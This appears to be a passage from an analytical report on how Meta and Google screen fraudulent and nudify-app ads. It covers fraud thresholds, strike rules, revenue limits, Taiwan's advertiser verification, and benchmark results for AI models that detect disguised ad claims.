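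The threshold implies something about how a platform weighs its two possible mistakes. Let p be the estimated probability of fraud, W the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and M the cost of missing a fraudster. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. A ban is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

p > W / (W + M)

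The best threshold is therefore the cost of a wrong ban divided by the sum of the two costs. A threshold of 0.95 is best when W is 19 times M. The table uses M = 1 and W = 19 to calculate both costs for groups of 100 advertisers with the same estimate.

| Estimated probability of fraud | Honest advertisers among the 100 | Cost of banning all 100 | Cost of banning none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 50 |
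| 90% | 10 | 190 | 90 |
| 95% | 5 | 95 | 95 |
| 99% | 1 | 19 | 99 |

In the 90% row, nine of every ten advertisers are fraudsters, but a platform with these weights would ban none of them. A platform would set its threshold at 50% if it considered a missed fraudster as bad as a wrong ban, and at 25% if it considered a missed fraudster three times as bad.

The 19-to-1 ratio could arise if Meta counted only its own costs, because a wrong ban loses it a customer while users bear most of the losses from a scam. Nobody at Meta needs to have calculated the ratio or to believe that an honest advertiser matters 19 times as much as a fraud victim.

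The calculation also assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that 95% of the advertisers given a score of 95% are fraudsters. Scores often run too high when violations are rare. In the earlier invented example of thresholds, the screener scored 2,040 ads between 0.5 and 0.9, but only 150 of them, or 7%, broke the rules. If only 80% of the advertisers that Meta scores at 95% are fraudsters, the implied ratio is 4 instead of 19. Meta could check the calibration by investigating a random sample of advertisers just below the threshold.

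### Higher prices and strike counts

Meta still penalizes some suspects below the 95% threshold. Advertisers bid in an auction for each chance to show an ad, and since 2024 Meta has made likely fraudsters bid more to win, which the documents call "penalty bids". Stone said the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue.

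Penalty bids weaken the conclusion about the threshold because they give Meta an alternative to doing nothing. If a higher price halves the harm a fraudster does and costs honest advertisers nothing, a 95% threshold implies a ratio of 9.5 instead of 19.

But a higher price mainly drives out advertisers with thin profit margins, and these may be the honest ones. Suppose a small shop makes $12 on each new customer before advertising and a scam makes $30, and both pay $10 in ads to win a customer. If Meta doubles the price, the shop goes from a $2 profit to an $8 loss, while the scam still makes $10. A nudify app that charges $9.99 a week and has low running costs could probably pay more too. Santa Clara County alleges that the system also raises prices for legitimate advertisers, because they bid against the scammers Meta lets in.

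One document describes an advertiser that was among Meta's 200 largest in the world. More than half of its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices, and Meta responded by charging it more. Meta told Reuters that it later ended the relationship. Reuters visited the advertiser's registered address and found that it didn't exist.

Meta also counts violations, or strikes, against each advertiser. According to a 2024 document, Meta had to flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it. Some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open. EMARKETER's *Instagram and Facebook face 'epidemic of scams,' becoming a base for fraud* gives a threshold of eight to 32 strikes, or four to 16 if a Meta employee escalated the case, based on a document the Wall Street Journal reviewed.

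The number of fraudulent ads that run before an advertiser reaches a strike limit depends on the limit and on the share of those ads the screener catches. If it catches 60%, about five will have run by the time it has caught eight, and about 333 by the time it has caught 500. An advertiser who opens a new account also starts again with no strikes. If Meta applied the eight-strike rule to each account separately, a network of 170 business accounts, the number CrushAI allegedly had, could collect 1,190 flags without any account reaching the limit. Counting strikes by payment method, landing page or account manager would prevent most of this.

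Complaints did not always lead to a ban. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still live more than six months later. Meta took those two down after Reuters asked about them.

### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and noted that the amount included revenue from harmless ads blocked by mistake. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

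According to a separate document, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with "higher legal risk." If each dollar of blocked ads cost Meta a dollar, the team could have blocked less than 4% of that revenue before reaching its $135 million limit. The share was probably higher, because when Meta blocks an ad, the next bidder in the auction takes its place and pays nearly as much. If Meta recovered 90% of the money this way, the team could block $1.35 billion in ads before losing $135 million.

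Meta's own targets support a looser reading of the 0.15% limit. The company planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop of 2.8 percentage points, or almost 19 times the limit. The two numbers are compatible only if replacement ads offset most of the lost revenue, other teams' work counted separately, or the limit was flexible, as Stone said.

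Even a flexible limit on lost revenue matters to a screener because wrongly blocked ads count toward it. A team that blocks many legitimate ads reaches the limit sooner and has to leave more scams running, so better precision would let it catch more scams without losing more revenue.

### Flagged ads that keep running

Meta pays its 11 main Chinese resellers a commission of about 10% and gives their accounts protection known internally as "whitelisting" or "mistake prevention". If automated systems flag an ad from one of these accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen. According to one internal document, this gives scammers enough time to "accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

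There is a reasonable argument for a second review, since software makes mistakes that would otherwise cost a reseller's honest clients sales. But Meta could pause the ad during the review, which would put the burden of the delay on advertisers rather than users.

The protection also covers accounts where flags are probably most reliable. Meta estimated that about 19% of its 2024 revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. If 19% of ads broke the rules, a screener with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would have 91% precision, compared with 18% in the earlier example, where 0.5% of ads broke the rules. The 19% is a share of revenue, so the share of ads could be quite different, but it would have to be very low for most flags on these accounts to be mistakes.

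One official reseller advertises this protection on its website, promising an "80% lower chance of suspension". In May 2025, Meta staff examined 800 ad accounts that had brought in $28 million from violating ads in the previous month, and found that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with partner protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the resellers, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

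In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, a former head of business integrity at Meta, suggested a simpler remedy. Meta could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the agencies that exceed a set rate each quarter or year. Meta says it already pays lower commissions to Chinese partners that run too many violating ads.

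### What Meta's consultant found

In 2024 Meta hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. Propellerfish's methods included mystery shopping, in which a researcher poses as a customer. Reuters reported that Propellerfish did not identify some of its sources, so outsiders can't check every claim. But Meta commissioned the work for its own use, and Propellerfish had little obvious reason to make its client look bad.

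They found that fake and stolen user accounts were widespread, and called buying accounts "trivially easy". Chinese technology companies sold tools that hid advertisers' identities and made fraudulent ads look harmless. Some advertisers used AI to make fake documents in case Meta asked for verification. Specialists in "ad optimization" looked for weaknesses in Meta's enforcement and ran campaigns for scams and banned goods. One specialist told the mystery shopper that it made little difference to them whether an ad broke the rules.

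A seller who buys from these suppliers needs no technical skill, so blocking one seller leaves the disguise available to others, and many unrelated sellers probably use the same tools. Meta could buy the tools, identify the traces they leave in an account or a landing page, and search for those traces everywhere. To catch the fake documents, it would have to check them with the authority named on them, since an image of an identity card proves very little now that AI can make one.

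Propellerfish also concluded that "Meta's own behaviour and policies" encouraged corruption in this market. Would-be abusers considered Meta's enforcement inconsistent, TikTok's stricter, and Google's identity checks thorough. In April 2025, an internal Meta review of fraudsters' forums concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google. Both findings describe how sellers see the platforms, which is useful evidence of where they will try first, but they don't measure how many ads get through.

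### Meta's figures about its own screening

Stone told Reuters in November 2025 that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far that year. In December he said Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners over 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. Meta said it removed over 159 million scam ads in all of 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to EMARKETER's *Scam ads rampant on major platforms despite EU crackdown*.

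The 92% covers only the ads Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed. The same applies to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026), which reports that Meta removed 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.9% of them before users reported them. If Meta had removed 99% of all fake accounts, about 11 million would have remained, easily enough to supply the market that Propellerfish described.

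The 58% drop in user reports is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on what Meta's software catches. It could reflect a real fall in scams, but people may also stop reporting if nothing happens when they do. In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them. European consumer groups reported nearly 900 suspicious ads to Meta, TikTok and Google between December 2025 and March 2026, and the platforms took down 27% of them.

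Removal figures also depend on how the rules define a scam. When Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its policies. The rest, according to an internal presentation, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies. A screener that enforced the written policy perfectly would have let through about three quarters of the 146 examples.

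### From scams to nudify apps

The documents Reuters described concern scams, illegal gambling, sexual services and other banned products. The stories don't mention nudify apps, so applying the documents to nudify ads is an inference, which is stronger for some practices than for others.

Reseller protection is the most likely to carry over, because it applies to ads flagged under any of Meta's advertising rules. AdNews' *Ads for child sexual exploitation reportedly ran across Instagram and Facebook* (2026) names the reseller from the July 2026 audit, the same company that supplied one of Horwitz's test accounts. The Tech Transparency Project also found that Meta's Chinese partners, one of them state-controlled, had placed several of the ads with apparent child sexual abuse imagery. But the reseller AdNews named placed very few of the ads in Indicator's September 2026 sample, so its protected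 accounts can't explain most of the ads for nudify websites.

The strike rules may apply to those ads, since more than half of them promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had already reported. But the documents describe strikes for financial fraud, and Meta may be stricter about sexual exploitation. The 95% threshold is the least certain to apply, because it is for a system that predicts whether an advertiser is a fraudster, while Meta looks for nudify ads with detectors that analyze the ad itself.

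The revenue limit would have done little to protect nudify sellers even if it had been strict. Even if they had paid $325 per ad, as scam advertisers in the political category did, Indicator's 11,336 ads would have brought Meta about $3.7 million, less than 3% of the $135 million limit. The 84,000 ads that AI Forensics linked to its 444 apps would have brought in about $27 million. If revenue explains why Meta doesn't screen these ads more strictly, Meta is more likely worried about losing money by wrongly blocking ordinary photo editors and face-swap apps, whose ads look much the same.

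## What happened when enforcement changed

For about half a year in 2024, Meta screened its Chinese advertisers much more strictly than before, then ended the stricter screening. Changes like this are the closest outsiders get to an experiment on a real platform's ad review, but their effects are easy to misread because platforms often change several things at once.

### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

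In April 2024, Meta staff told its safety operations leaders that the company needed to invest much more to reduce the growing harm from Chinese ads. Meta set up an anti-fraud team for China, and the share of its Chinese ad revenue from scams and other banned ads then fell from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024, Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham reported. Meta told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta earned $18.4 billion from China in 2024, so a drop of ten percentage points is worth roughly $1.8 billion a year.

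A late 2024 document attributes the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone, however, said the company had always intended the team to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. According to a February 2025 document, Meta stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with those from the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said Meta made that decision to focus on the highest-risk harms worldwide.

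The fall and rebound together are stronger evidence of the team's effect than the fall alone, because a coincidental cause would have had to start and stop when the team did. But the team's end may not explain the whole rebound, since Meta also shelved other anti-scam measures that had worked in internal tests and lifted a freeze, in place since 2023, on approving new Chinese agencies.

Lifting the freeze probably explains little of the rebound. The newly approved agencies were bringing in ads at a rate of $240 million a year, and Meta found that half of those ads broke its rules. That is $120 million a year, compared with about $1.3 billion for a rise of seven percentage points. Meta also reimposed the freeze in late 2024. Unless the new agencies grew enormously in a few months, most of the additional banned ads came through agencies that Meta already worked with.

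In early 2025, Meta also began paying lower commissions to agencies that placed too many violating ads, which should have pushed the share down. In May, when staff proposed closing some of the worst accounts, they predicted that the advertisers would switch to accounts Meta had left open and that "the revenue will return".

### Advertiser verification in Taiwan and elsewhere

Taiwan forced a more lasting change. In 2023 it ordered social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Meta requested and got an extension, but its progress didn't satisfy regulators, who in 2024 told platforms to verify every advertiser. According to the Reuters investigation that Carrier Management republished, regulators warned Meta that it would be fined $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profit in Taiwan, and the company complied.

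Before Taiwan required verification, about 18% of Meta's advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke the company's rules against false advertising or banned products. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately cut scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it, which include Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reports that over a year, investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%.

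These figures don't necessarily conflict. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general. The ministry measured two types of scam, after a year in which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a portal for citizens' reports, and worked with companies to detect scams. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show how much verification contributed.

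The 29% is also lower than one might expect. Meta found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that refers to the total amount, blocking all the unverified advertisers would have cut problematic advertising by 67%. Some of them presumably passed the check, perhaps with a borrowed identity, and other violators may have won the ad space that the blocked ones left.

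Many of the blocked ads ran in other countries instead. An advertiser can choose several countries for one campaign, and when Meta could no longer show an unverified advertiser's ads in Taiwan, its system showed them more often in the remaining countries. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way. A March 2025 document described the revenue as "redistributed/rerouted" and added that the harm would move in the same way.

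This displacement can also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose Taiwan and a neighbour each have 100 scam ads, and verification in Taiwan pushes 29 of Taiwan's ads to the neighbour. Taiwan then has 71 and the neighbour 129. Someone using the neighbour as a baseline would see a gap of 58 ads and conclude that verification works very well, although the total is still 200.

Meta's staff concluded that the company would only be relocating scams unless it verified advertisers everywhere. According to the documents, this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue lost by blocking unverified advertisers. Based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion a year, though some of it would be money from scams rather than honest businesses. Staff planned to announce voluntary verification of all advertisers in the first half of 2025, but Meta's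 leadership postponed the announcement and then cancelled it.

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation, and pointed to a 50% fall in user reports of scams over the past year.

Meta has since set a target, in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. The share was 55% in 2024. Meta says it will verify advertisers in the highest-risk categories and that the rest of the revenue will come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops.

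Meta's target is a share of revenue, and nudify sellers are such small advertisers that Meta could reach 90% without verifying any of them. The remaining tenth of its 2024 revenue is about $16 billion, and the rough estimate for all the ads that AI Forensics counted is $27 million, less than 0.2% of that tenth. A rule based on risk also requires Meta to recognise risky advertisers first, which sellers posing as photo editors try to prevent. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, yet almost all the advertisers that Dekker found using mismatched addresses had passed its check.

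Verification also does nothing about unpaid promotion. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a long-running fraud that imitated the parcel-delivery pages of Taiwanese convenience stores. Its operators built audiences with harmless pages about shopping deals and sent the fraudulent link by private message. Taiwan's count of scam ads would not include these pages or messages, so it could have fallen partly because scammers switched from ads to private messages.

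### Meta's measures against nudify apps

Besides the detector for nudify ads that contain no nudity, Meta's June 2025 measures included matching software that finds copies of ads it had removed. Meta also worked with outside experts to expand the list of terms, phrases and emojis its systems look for. Its investigators had begun tracing whole networks of accounts, using methods developed to counter covert political campaigns.

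The announcement included little to counter cloaking. When Meta later sued a Vietnamese advertiser over cloaking, it said it was still investing in AI to detect the practice. Meta also sent cease-and-desist letters to eight marketing consultants who sold ways to evade its enforcement.

According to Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company ran six network investigations in 2025 and took action against 771 Facebook users and 230 pages. A few hundred pages can carry many ads. The CrushAI network averaged about 640 per page, and at that rate 230 pages would have run nearly 150,000.

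Meta also shares the web addresses of nudify sites and apps through Lantern, a programme in which technology companies exchange signs of child safety violations so that each can investigate on its own service. It shared more than 3,800 addresses between the end of March 2025 and the June announcement, or about 1,600 a month. By March 2026 the total had risen to just over 5,500, or about 190 more a month since June. The slowdown may be because Meta started with a backlog of old addresses, or because it was finding fewer new ones.

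There is no published figure for how many of these addresses other companies blocked. An address is useful only until the seller replaces it, and only if the recipient checks new ads against the list. Meta itself evidently didn't always check, since it ran new ads for domains that Indicator had already reported to it.

A faster method is to watch for new domain registrations. In the Taiwanese delivery fraud, Meta matched new domains against the name of the imitated brand and blocked many of them before anyone on its platforms saw them. Something similar might have worked against CrushAI's seller, who registered most of the Crushmate domains on two days. This method would fail against a seller who gives every site an unrelated name.

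The lawsuit seeks a Hong Kong court order to stop the company behind CrushAI from advertising on Meta's platforms. Meta's March 2026 report describes the case only as filed, and no ruling appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta had been acting against this advertiser since 2023, so the company had kept advertising despite a long series of removals.

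CrushAI's advertising may have shrunk before the lawsuit. In January 2025, 404 Media found about 230 of its ads for one domain alone. On the day Meta announced the lawsuit, Indicator did a quick search and found 13 active ads for a CrushAI site and more than 100 for other nudify services. The searches weren't identical, but if they are roughly comparable, most of the drop came between January and June, after press reports and a senator's letter. Meta's investigators had also begun disrupting nudify networks that year, and any of these could have contributed.

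Meta later sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 other companies that had advertised nudify apps, and to nine developers or advertisers linked to apps that fake a kiss. Such letters cost far less than lawsuits, but they work only on companies that can be found and have something to lose.

### Why the ad counts don't show a trend

Comparing two Indicator audits could suggest that the June 2025 measures changed nothing. *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* covers about three months after the announcement and works out at roughly 1,400 ads a month. Indicator's September 2026 audit works out at roughly 1,500 a month.

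One problem is that there is no comparable figure from before June 2025. The best-known earlier count is the 8,010 ads that Meta ran for CrushAI in the first two weeks of January, many times the later monthly rate. But a senator cited those two weeks because the count was so high, and an unusually high count is normally followed by a lower one whatever the platform does. Indicator counted more than 25,000 nudify ads in 2025, but that total covers the months both before and after the change, so it can't be used to compare them.

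The audits also differed in scope. Auditors find more ads as their lists of known sellers grow, even if sellers place no more ads than before. Sellers become harder to find when they shift from websites to apps, or from obvious ads to bland ones. A better detector could therefore lower the count simply because sellers respond with changes that also hide their ads from auditors.

Stricter enforcement can even raise the number of ads an auditor finds. If a seller wants to reach 10,000 people and Meta's systems remove each ad after it has reached 1,000, the seller needs ten ads. If Meta starts removing each ad after it has reached 100, the seller needs 100 ads, and an auditor would report ten times as many. Reach is a better measure. An auditor who searched for the same terms every month and recorded the number of people reached in Europe would have an approximate trend.

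Meta removed over 344,000 ads that tried to promote nudify apps between November 2025 and January 2026, about 3,700 a day. An audit by Indicator found 4,431 such ads that had appeared since December 4. That is 1.3% of the two figures combined, which would be the share of ads that got through if Indicator had found them all. If it had found only one in ten, the share would be 11%. Both percentages are rough because the two counts cover different periods. Meta's total also doesn't separate ads blocked before they ran from ads removed after people had seen them, so some ads could be in both counts.

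### What the companies say their newer AI catches

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) reports that in early tests, the systems caught 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no existing review team had found. They also caught twice as much content soliciting adult sexual services as the review teams did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Another system recognised a fake sporting goods shop from its combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. In broader testing, it reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%.

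If the AI caught twice as much of the same material as the review teams, the teams caught at most half of it. The announcement doesn't include how much the AI missed, so the share caught may have risen from 50% to 100%, or from 5% to 10%.

The 7% figure is more informative because it measures what users saw rather than what Meta caught, but it is modest. One December 2024 document estimated that Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. A 7% cut would remove about 1 billion of those and leave 14 billion. This only indicates the scale, because the two figures cover somewhat different kinds of ads.

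Google reports far larger numbers. According to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*, its systems, which use its Gemini models, blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. The rest could still include as many as 83 million ads that people saw. As with Meta's figures, the 99% is a share of only the ads Google eventually caught.

Google blocked 8.3 billion ads in 2025, up from 5.1 billion in 2024, while account suspensions fell from 39.2 million to 24.9 million. According to PPC Land's *Google's 2025 Ads Safety Report*, Google says Gemini detects an advertiser's intent better, which lets the company direct its enforcement more precisely. *Google blocked record 8.3 billion ads in 2025* (Gülen, 2026) describes a shift from suspending accounts to blocking individual ads, and says scammers' use of generative AI added to the number of blocked ads.

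In 2024 Google blocked about 130 ads for every account it suspended, and in 2025 about 333. Google may have stopped suspending honest advertisers over a single bad ad. It may also be leaving more bad advertisers' accounts active, which lets them submit another version after each rejection. Part of the increase in blocked ads could then be the same sellers trying again. The number of rejected ads per advertiser, and how often a rejected advertiser later got a similar ad approved, would help distinguish the two explanations.

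Changes in measurement can also look like changes on the platform. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the share of Instagram views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the rise to better training for the reviewers who label its samples, not to more nudity. Meta is now starting to use AI to measure how common violations are, which may shift its figures again. Because AI is also taking over more of the enforcement, it would be hard to tell whether a shift came from the new measurement or the new enforcement.

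Meta reports on the same page that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta calls this enforcement precision, but it is a share of all content, not of removed content. If Meta removed 0.15% of all content and half of those removals were mistakes, the figure would be 0.075%, while precision in the usual sense would be 50%. For a brief period that quarter, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

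Meta also tracks how many scam reports users file per million ad views, which adjusts for growth in advertising. Meta acknowledges that users under-report scams and that the measure depends on how well the reporting tools work. The measure would work poorly for nudify ads because their customers have little reason to complain.

### Laws and lawsuits

The main American law on fake nudes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law, which Meta supported, targets the images rather than the tools, so an ad for a nudify app that shows no real person's nude image would generally fall outside the removal requirement. Nobody appears to have measured the law's effect on nudify advertising, and a large effect would be surprising.

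Taiwan's law is the one with measured effects on ads, and those effects are probably due in large part to the size of the threatened fine. Scam ads in the political category earned Meta $325 each on average. At that rate, a $180,000 fine makes running a scam ad unprofitable when the chance of a fine is above about 0.2%. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only four times, for a total of about $590,000. That is far less than the $342 million a year that violating ads had been worth there, but Meta had already changed its system to avoid the fines.

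Elsewhere Meta expected penalties to cost less than the ads brought in. In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. Another said that six months' revenue from the scam ads with higher legal risk almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. It also said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy. Rules that made Meta repay victims could change the calculation, since Meta estimated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost it as much as $9.3 billion.

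In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post, including ads. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*, reports that Meta has cited it in asking a court to dismiss a case over fake investment ads that used the faces of real financial advisers. In its own lawsuit, Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped to create scam ads as well as profiting from them, Stanciuc reports. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to create, so tools like the one that rewrote Horwitz's test ad could matter in court.

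## Laboratory tests of AI screeners on disguised wording and images

Laboratory tests, unlike the figures Meta and Google publish, show how many violations an AI screener misses as well as how many it catches. Several teams have tested AI models on disguised ads, shopping listings and scam videos. None of the tests used nudify ads, so the scores don't show what share of those ads a screener would catch.

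### Wording that breaks a rule without a banned word

Suppose a platform bans ads claiming that a food treats insomnia, and an ad for a herbal tea reads, "My husband used to count the ceiling tiles until three. Not since March." A word filter would not block this text. Both sentences may be true, and a mattress company could lawfully run them. But anyone who reads them under a picture of the tea will understand that it helps people sleep, which is the claim the rule forbids.

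Copy like this is euphemistic because it breaks the rules through what a buyer will understand, without using a banned word or image. To catch it, a screener has to work out what the ad promises and for which product, then decide whether a rule covers that promise. Blocking every ad that hints at bad sleep would catch the tea, but it would also block ads from most mattress companies.

Motives are even harder to identify. *CHASM* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models confuse genuine product posts with covert ads. The dataset contains 4,992 posts from RedNote, a Chinese social network full of shopping tips. Of these, 612 (12.3%) were covert ads, whose authors were promoting a product for money while posing as ordinary users. Another 1,127 were genuine posts about products. People also had trouble telling the two apart. Single annotators got 78% of a set of check questions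 right, and majority votes among three raised that to 94%.

GPT-4o had the best overall results of the 15 models. It caught 83.6% of the covert ads, but only 46.4% of the posts it flagged were covert ads. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 92.1%, but only 27.3% of its flags were correct. Researchers often combine precision and recall into a single score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

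GPT-4o's F1 was 0.60. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, improved from 0.42 to 0.76 after training on labelled posts from the same collection. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Shopping listings under Chinese advertising law

*EVADE-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can connect a disguised claim to the rule it breaks. The team, which included staff of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, collected 25,380 texts and 48,000 images from shopping platform listings in six product categories: weight loss, body shaping, height growth, men's health, women's health and health supplements. Advertising experts helped the team write rules for each category, based on Chinese advertising law. Sellers had altered many of the listings to hint at claims that the rules forbid.

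The team grouped similar items, sampled from each group, ran models of various sizes on the sample, and discarded every item on which all the models agreed. Experts labelled the remaining 2,833 texts and 13,961 images. If an expert's label differed from the predictions of three strong models, the expert looked again, and a panel of five settled any remaining disputes.

Discarding the easy items makes the scores lower than they would be on ordinary listings. But models can also agree on a wrong answer, so the team may have discarded the listings that every model got wrong, which are the ones a platform most needs to study.

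The team tested 26 models. Each received a listing and the rules for its category, and had to name every rule the listing broke or answer that it broke none. Full accuracy is the share of listings where the model's answer matched the experts' labels exactly. Partial accuracy is the share where at least one label matched. Three other experts did the same task for comparison.

| | Text, partial | Text, full | Images, partial | Images, full |
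|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 54.6% (DeepSeek-R1) | 31.6% (GPT-4.1) | 58.8% (Claude 3.7) | 27.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Human experts | 69.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 51.4% |

The experts beat every model, but they matched the official labels exactly on only a little over half of the items, so much of the difficulty lies in deciding which rule applies. Neither measure shows how often a model would have correctly decided whether to block a listing. If a listing breaks the rule on medical claims and the model labels it as exaggeration, the model scores zero, even though blocking the listing would have been right.

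### How much clearer rules help

The rules for the six categories overlapped. Weight-loss products often promise better health, and health products often promise weight loss, so one sentence could fit several rules. The team merged the overlapping rules into a single set with 26 labels and reran the test. The scores rose, even though the instructions grew from about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to about 7,000.

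| | Full accuracy, separate rules | Full accuracy, merged rules | Partial accuracy, separate rules | Partial accuracy, merged rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, text | 31.6% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, images | 27.0% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, text | 27.2% | 49.5% | 38.5% | 51.7% |

Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because merging two labels means a model can no longer confuse them. GPT-4.1 gained 22 points in full accuracy but only about 6 in partial accuracy, so clearer rules seem mainly to have helped it name violations it had already noticed. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, improved substantially on both. Adding examples of allowed and forbidden content to the merged rules changed full accuracy by less than three points for every model but one, and lowered it for several.

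The researchers also examined 100 of GPT-4o's mistakes. In 46, the model noticed the suspicious detail but did not connect it to any rule, and in 33 it misunderstood the rule. Missing or altered information accounted for 13 mistakes, and distorted or covered-up images for only 4. GPT-4o could usually see through the disguise but failed to apply the rules correctly.

Full accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.8% when GPT-4o described each image and GPT-4.1 judged the description.

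*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured more cleanly what policy text contributes, using real ads from Taboola, a company that places ads on news sites. A model judged each ad's text and thumbnail image against Taboola's written policy. The researchers changed one section of the policy at a time by removing it, cutting it to one sentence, or replacing it with rules that an AI agent had compiled from web searches. The table shows the F1 scores.

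| Policy section | Removed | One sentence | Written by AI | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Financial claims | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Exploitative content | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Offensive content | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Expert rules helped most with financial claims, where a model can't infer the company's own requirements for wording and disclaimers. They barely helped with misrepresentation, presumably because detecting it often requires facts that aren't in the ad.

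A policy on nudify ads would probably fall somewhere in between. A platform can specify whether a face-swap app without a filter counts as a nudify app, and a model given that rule should become more consistent. But the model can't learn from the policy whether a particular app has a filter.

### Scores of newer and specialised models

Alibaba staff have since run newer models on EVADE-Bench's test images. *Yuvion VL* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports each model's full accuracy, averaged over three versions of the task, one with separate rules and two with merged rules. Kimi K2.5 scored 53.4%, GPT-5.4 50.8%, Qwen3.5-Plus 50.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 46.9%.

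Averaging the 2025 results in the same way gives 48.2% for GPT-4o and 45.4% for Claude 3.7. The newer models from the same two companies scored only one to three points higher, although the 2025 figures cover all the images and the 2026 figures only a fifth of them. One explanation is that even experts disagree about the labels, which leaves little room to improve. Developers have also released stronger models since that test.

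Training on labelled examples helped more. Alibaba's own model, which has 32 billion parameters and is far smaller than GPT-5.4, scored 58.9% after training, compared with 45.2% for its base model. Its training data included the benchmark's own training images, so it was tested on the same kinds of listing and rules it had been trained on.

Such practice can lower a model's scores when the rules change. Qiu and colleagues also ran an internal test with revised review standards in the instructions. On Chinese listings with images, the version of their model that answers without reasoning first scored 48.3, down from 58.6 for the model it started from. The version that reasons first improved from 56.0 to 62.5, but GPT-5.4 scored higher than both, at 67.3. A platform that extends a ban, as Meta did to cover apps that fake a kiss, needs a screener that follows the new rule immediately.

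The highest score comes from the short-video company Kuaishou. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the platform's ad rules, first with worked examples of reasoning and then with rewards for correct answers. Training raised its F1 on real video ads from 0.68 to 0.97.

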